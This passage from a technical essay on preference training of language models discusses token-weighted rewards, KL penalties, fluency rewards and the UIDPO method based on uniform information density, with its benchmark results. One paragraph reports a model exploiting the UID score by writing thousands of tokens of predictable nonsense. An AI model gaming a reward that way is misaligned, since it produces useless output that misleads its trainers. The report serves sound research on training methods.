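The software needs the full set of next-token probabilities and a list that assigns every token in the vocabulary to a word class. That list can only be approximate, because words like "firm" belong to several classes and many tokens are fragments of words. Rescaling by each answer's own average brings back a small dependence on the chosen words, which a fixed constant avoids.

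Applying the same weights to good and bad answers takes almost no computation, and the weights' biases then cancel if the relevant choice points are equally common in both. This may lower task performance, because some methods, such as Dutulescu and colleagues' GAW-PO, deliberately treat the two differently.

The KL penalty should stay uniform even when the advantages are weighted, as in Hu and colleagues' DATC. A uniform penalty resists a change in the probability of "the" as strongly as the same change in the probability of a noun. The weighted DPO of Huang and colleagues can't weight the reward and leave the penalty uniform, because a single term serves as both. A designer could add a separate, uniform penalty to that loss, but this requires running the reference model, which uses memory and time, and a strong penalty also slows learning of the task.

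### Add a reward for fluency or register

If changing the weights isn't enough, the designer can reward good prose directly. The captioning studies offer two precedents. SPIDEr paired a content score with a phrase score, and Guo and colleagues limited the model to common word sequences. For a large model, the designer could instead add a score from a reward model trained on judgements of readability.

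Nieth and colleagues suggest training models to reduce their measured distance from human writing in a register, though they haven't tried it. That distance describes a collection of texts, so it doesn't immediately give a reward for one answer. A natural way to derive one is

$$s(y) = \overline{k(y, x_{\text{human}})} - \overline{k(y, y'_{\text{model}})}$$

The first term is the answer's average similarity to human texts, and the second is its average similarity to the model's other answers. If these are 0.30 and 0.40, the score is −0.10, and training pushes the model away from its usual answers and towards the human texts.

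This would require several hundred human texts for each register, a tagger that runs on every sampled answer, and answers of about 400 tokens for stable counts. The designer would also have to decide which register suits each prompt. Even then, a model could match the feature counts without becoming clearer. Nieth and colleagues warn that texts close to human writing on these features may not be fluent or accurate.

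### Uniform information density

A different kind of fluency term, which needs no tagger or reference texts, comes from the uniform information density (UID) hypothesis in psycholinguistics. This hypothesis proposes that people spread information evenly over a sentence when grammar gives them a choice. A word's information is its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability given the words before it.

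*A Cognitive Regularizer for Language Modeling* (Wei, Meister and Cotterell, 2021) explains the idea with the optional "that" in "My boss confirmed [that] we are crazy". Without "that", "we" both signals the start of a new clause and begins its content, so it has high surprisal. Adding "that" spreads the information over two words. In "My boss thinks [that] I am crazy", "I" is easier to predict, so "that" is less useful.

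The idea is relevant to telegraphic prose, which omits the function words that would make its content words easier to predict. *The Role of UID for the Usage of Verb Phrase Ellipsis* lists studies that used UID to explain when writers and speakers leave out function words, including articles in German newspaper text.

The evidence for UID is mixed, however. Juzek (2024), in *Signal Smoothing and Syntactic Choices*, tested it on 936 pairs of English sentences covering nine constructions, with each pair made up of a sentence someone had produced and an invented alternative. Two versions of UID picked the real sentence 53% and 52% of the time on average, slightly worse than always choosing the more common construction (55%). Choosing the sentence with lower average surprisal did better, at 64%. *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue* (2026)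 argues for a related account, in which speakers reduce surprisal rather than even it out.

Juzek also cites a German study in which leaving out articles made information less even from word to word but more even from one part of speech to the next. A UID term might therefore favor keeping some articles and dropping others. *Expect the Unexpected?* (2026) treats UID as one tendency among several competing pressures, which seems fair.

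UID had small benefits as a training aid in early experiments. Wei and colleagues penalised uneven surprisal while training small language models in ten languages. The models predicted new text slightly better in every language, by about 1% in English, and wrote longer text with a more varied vocabulary.

### A preference method based on UID

Li and Xu (2026), in *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization*, brought the idea to preference training with a method called UIDPO. It builds on SimPO, a relative of DPO that scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and doesn't use a reference model. UIDPO replaces that score with

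$$r = \beta\big[\alpha\,U_{\text{global}} - (1-\alpha)\,U_{\text{local}}\big]$$

U_global is the standard deviation of the tokens' log-probabilities over the whole answer. U_local measures sudden jumps. It is the average of |a − 2b + c| over every run of three tokens, where a, b and c are their log-probabilities. The sequence −1, −2, −3 changes steadily and gives 0, while −1, −5, −1 gives 8.

Training increases the gap in this score between preferred and rejected answers. The method therefore favours smooth changes from token to token but also a wide range over the whole answer, which is the opposite of what UID originally proposed. Li and Xu argue that long texts naturally move between easy and dense passages.

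They trained Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) on about 60,000 preference pairs, with α set to 0.25:

| Benchmark | Before training | SimPO | UIDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 as judge, corrected for length | 26.0% | 51.9% | 49.0% |
| AlpacaEval 2, Llama as judge, corrected for length | 45.8% | 60.8% | 63.2% |
| Arena-Hard, Llama as judge | 40.8% | 66.6% | 62.7% |
| MT-Bench, Llama as judge (out of 10) | 7.2 | 7.3 | 7.5 |

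The two methods are roughly equal. Li and Xu estimate the random error on AlpacaEval 2 at about 2.5 points, so the differences there could easily be due to chance.

The score is also easy to exploit. Rewarding only an even spread over the whole answer increased a Mistral model's average answer from 1,500 tokens to 7,221, because long stretches of predictable nonsense keep the standard deviation low. Rewarding only a wide spread cut the average to 812 tokens. The local term seems to prevent most of this.

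To test the effect on grammar, Li and Xu took 4,817 clauses from telephone conversations in which "that" was optional. They called "that" necessary if including it made the model's probabilities change more smoothly, and redundant otherwise. They checked whether the model gave "that" a higher probability than the first word of the clause. The model got 37% more cases of necessary "that" right after UIDPO training than before training, and 25% more after SimPO training.

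Most of this gain comes from how they sorted the clauses. Each model's own probabilities decide which cases are necessary, so the groups differ in size. Converting the published counts to shares gives a much smaller improvement:

| | Before training | SimPO | UIDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clauses where "that" is necessary | 681 | 798 | 867 |
| Share where the model prefers "that" | 73% | 77% | 78% |
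| Clauses where "that" is redundant | 4,067 | 3,950 | 3,881 |
| Share where the model leaves it out | 9% | 9% | 9% |

All three models strongly favour "that", although the speakers had left it out in 80% of the clauses.

Another of their measurements is more useful for judging whether the method protects function words. Before training, "that" was typically about 11 times as likely as the first word of the clause. The ratio fell to about 8 after ordinary preference training with SimPO, but only to about 10 after UIDPO.

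That result is encouraging, but it concerns one word, and neither method used token weights based on word class. The study also didn't measure lexical density or articles. UIDPO replaces the usual preference score, so a designer who wanted to keep a token-weighted reward would have to add the local term to that reward with a small coefficient. That combination is untested, and the designer would need to watch answer length from the first steps of training.
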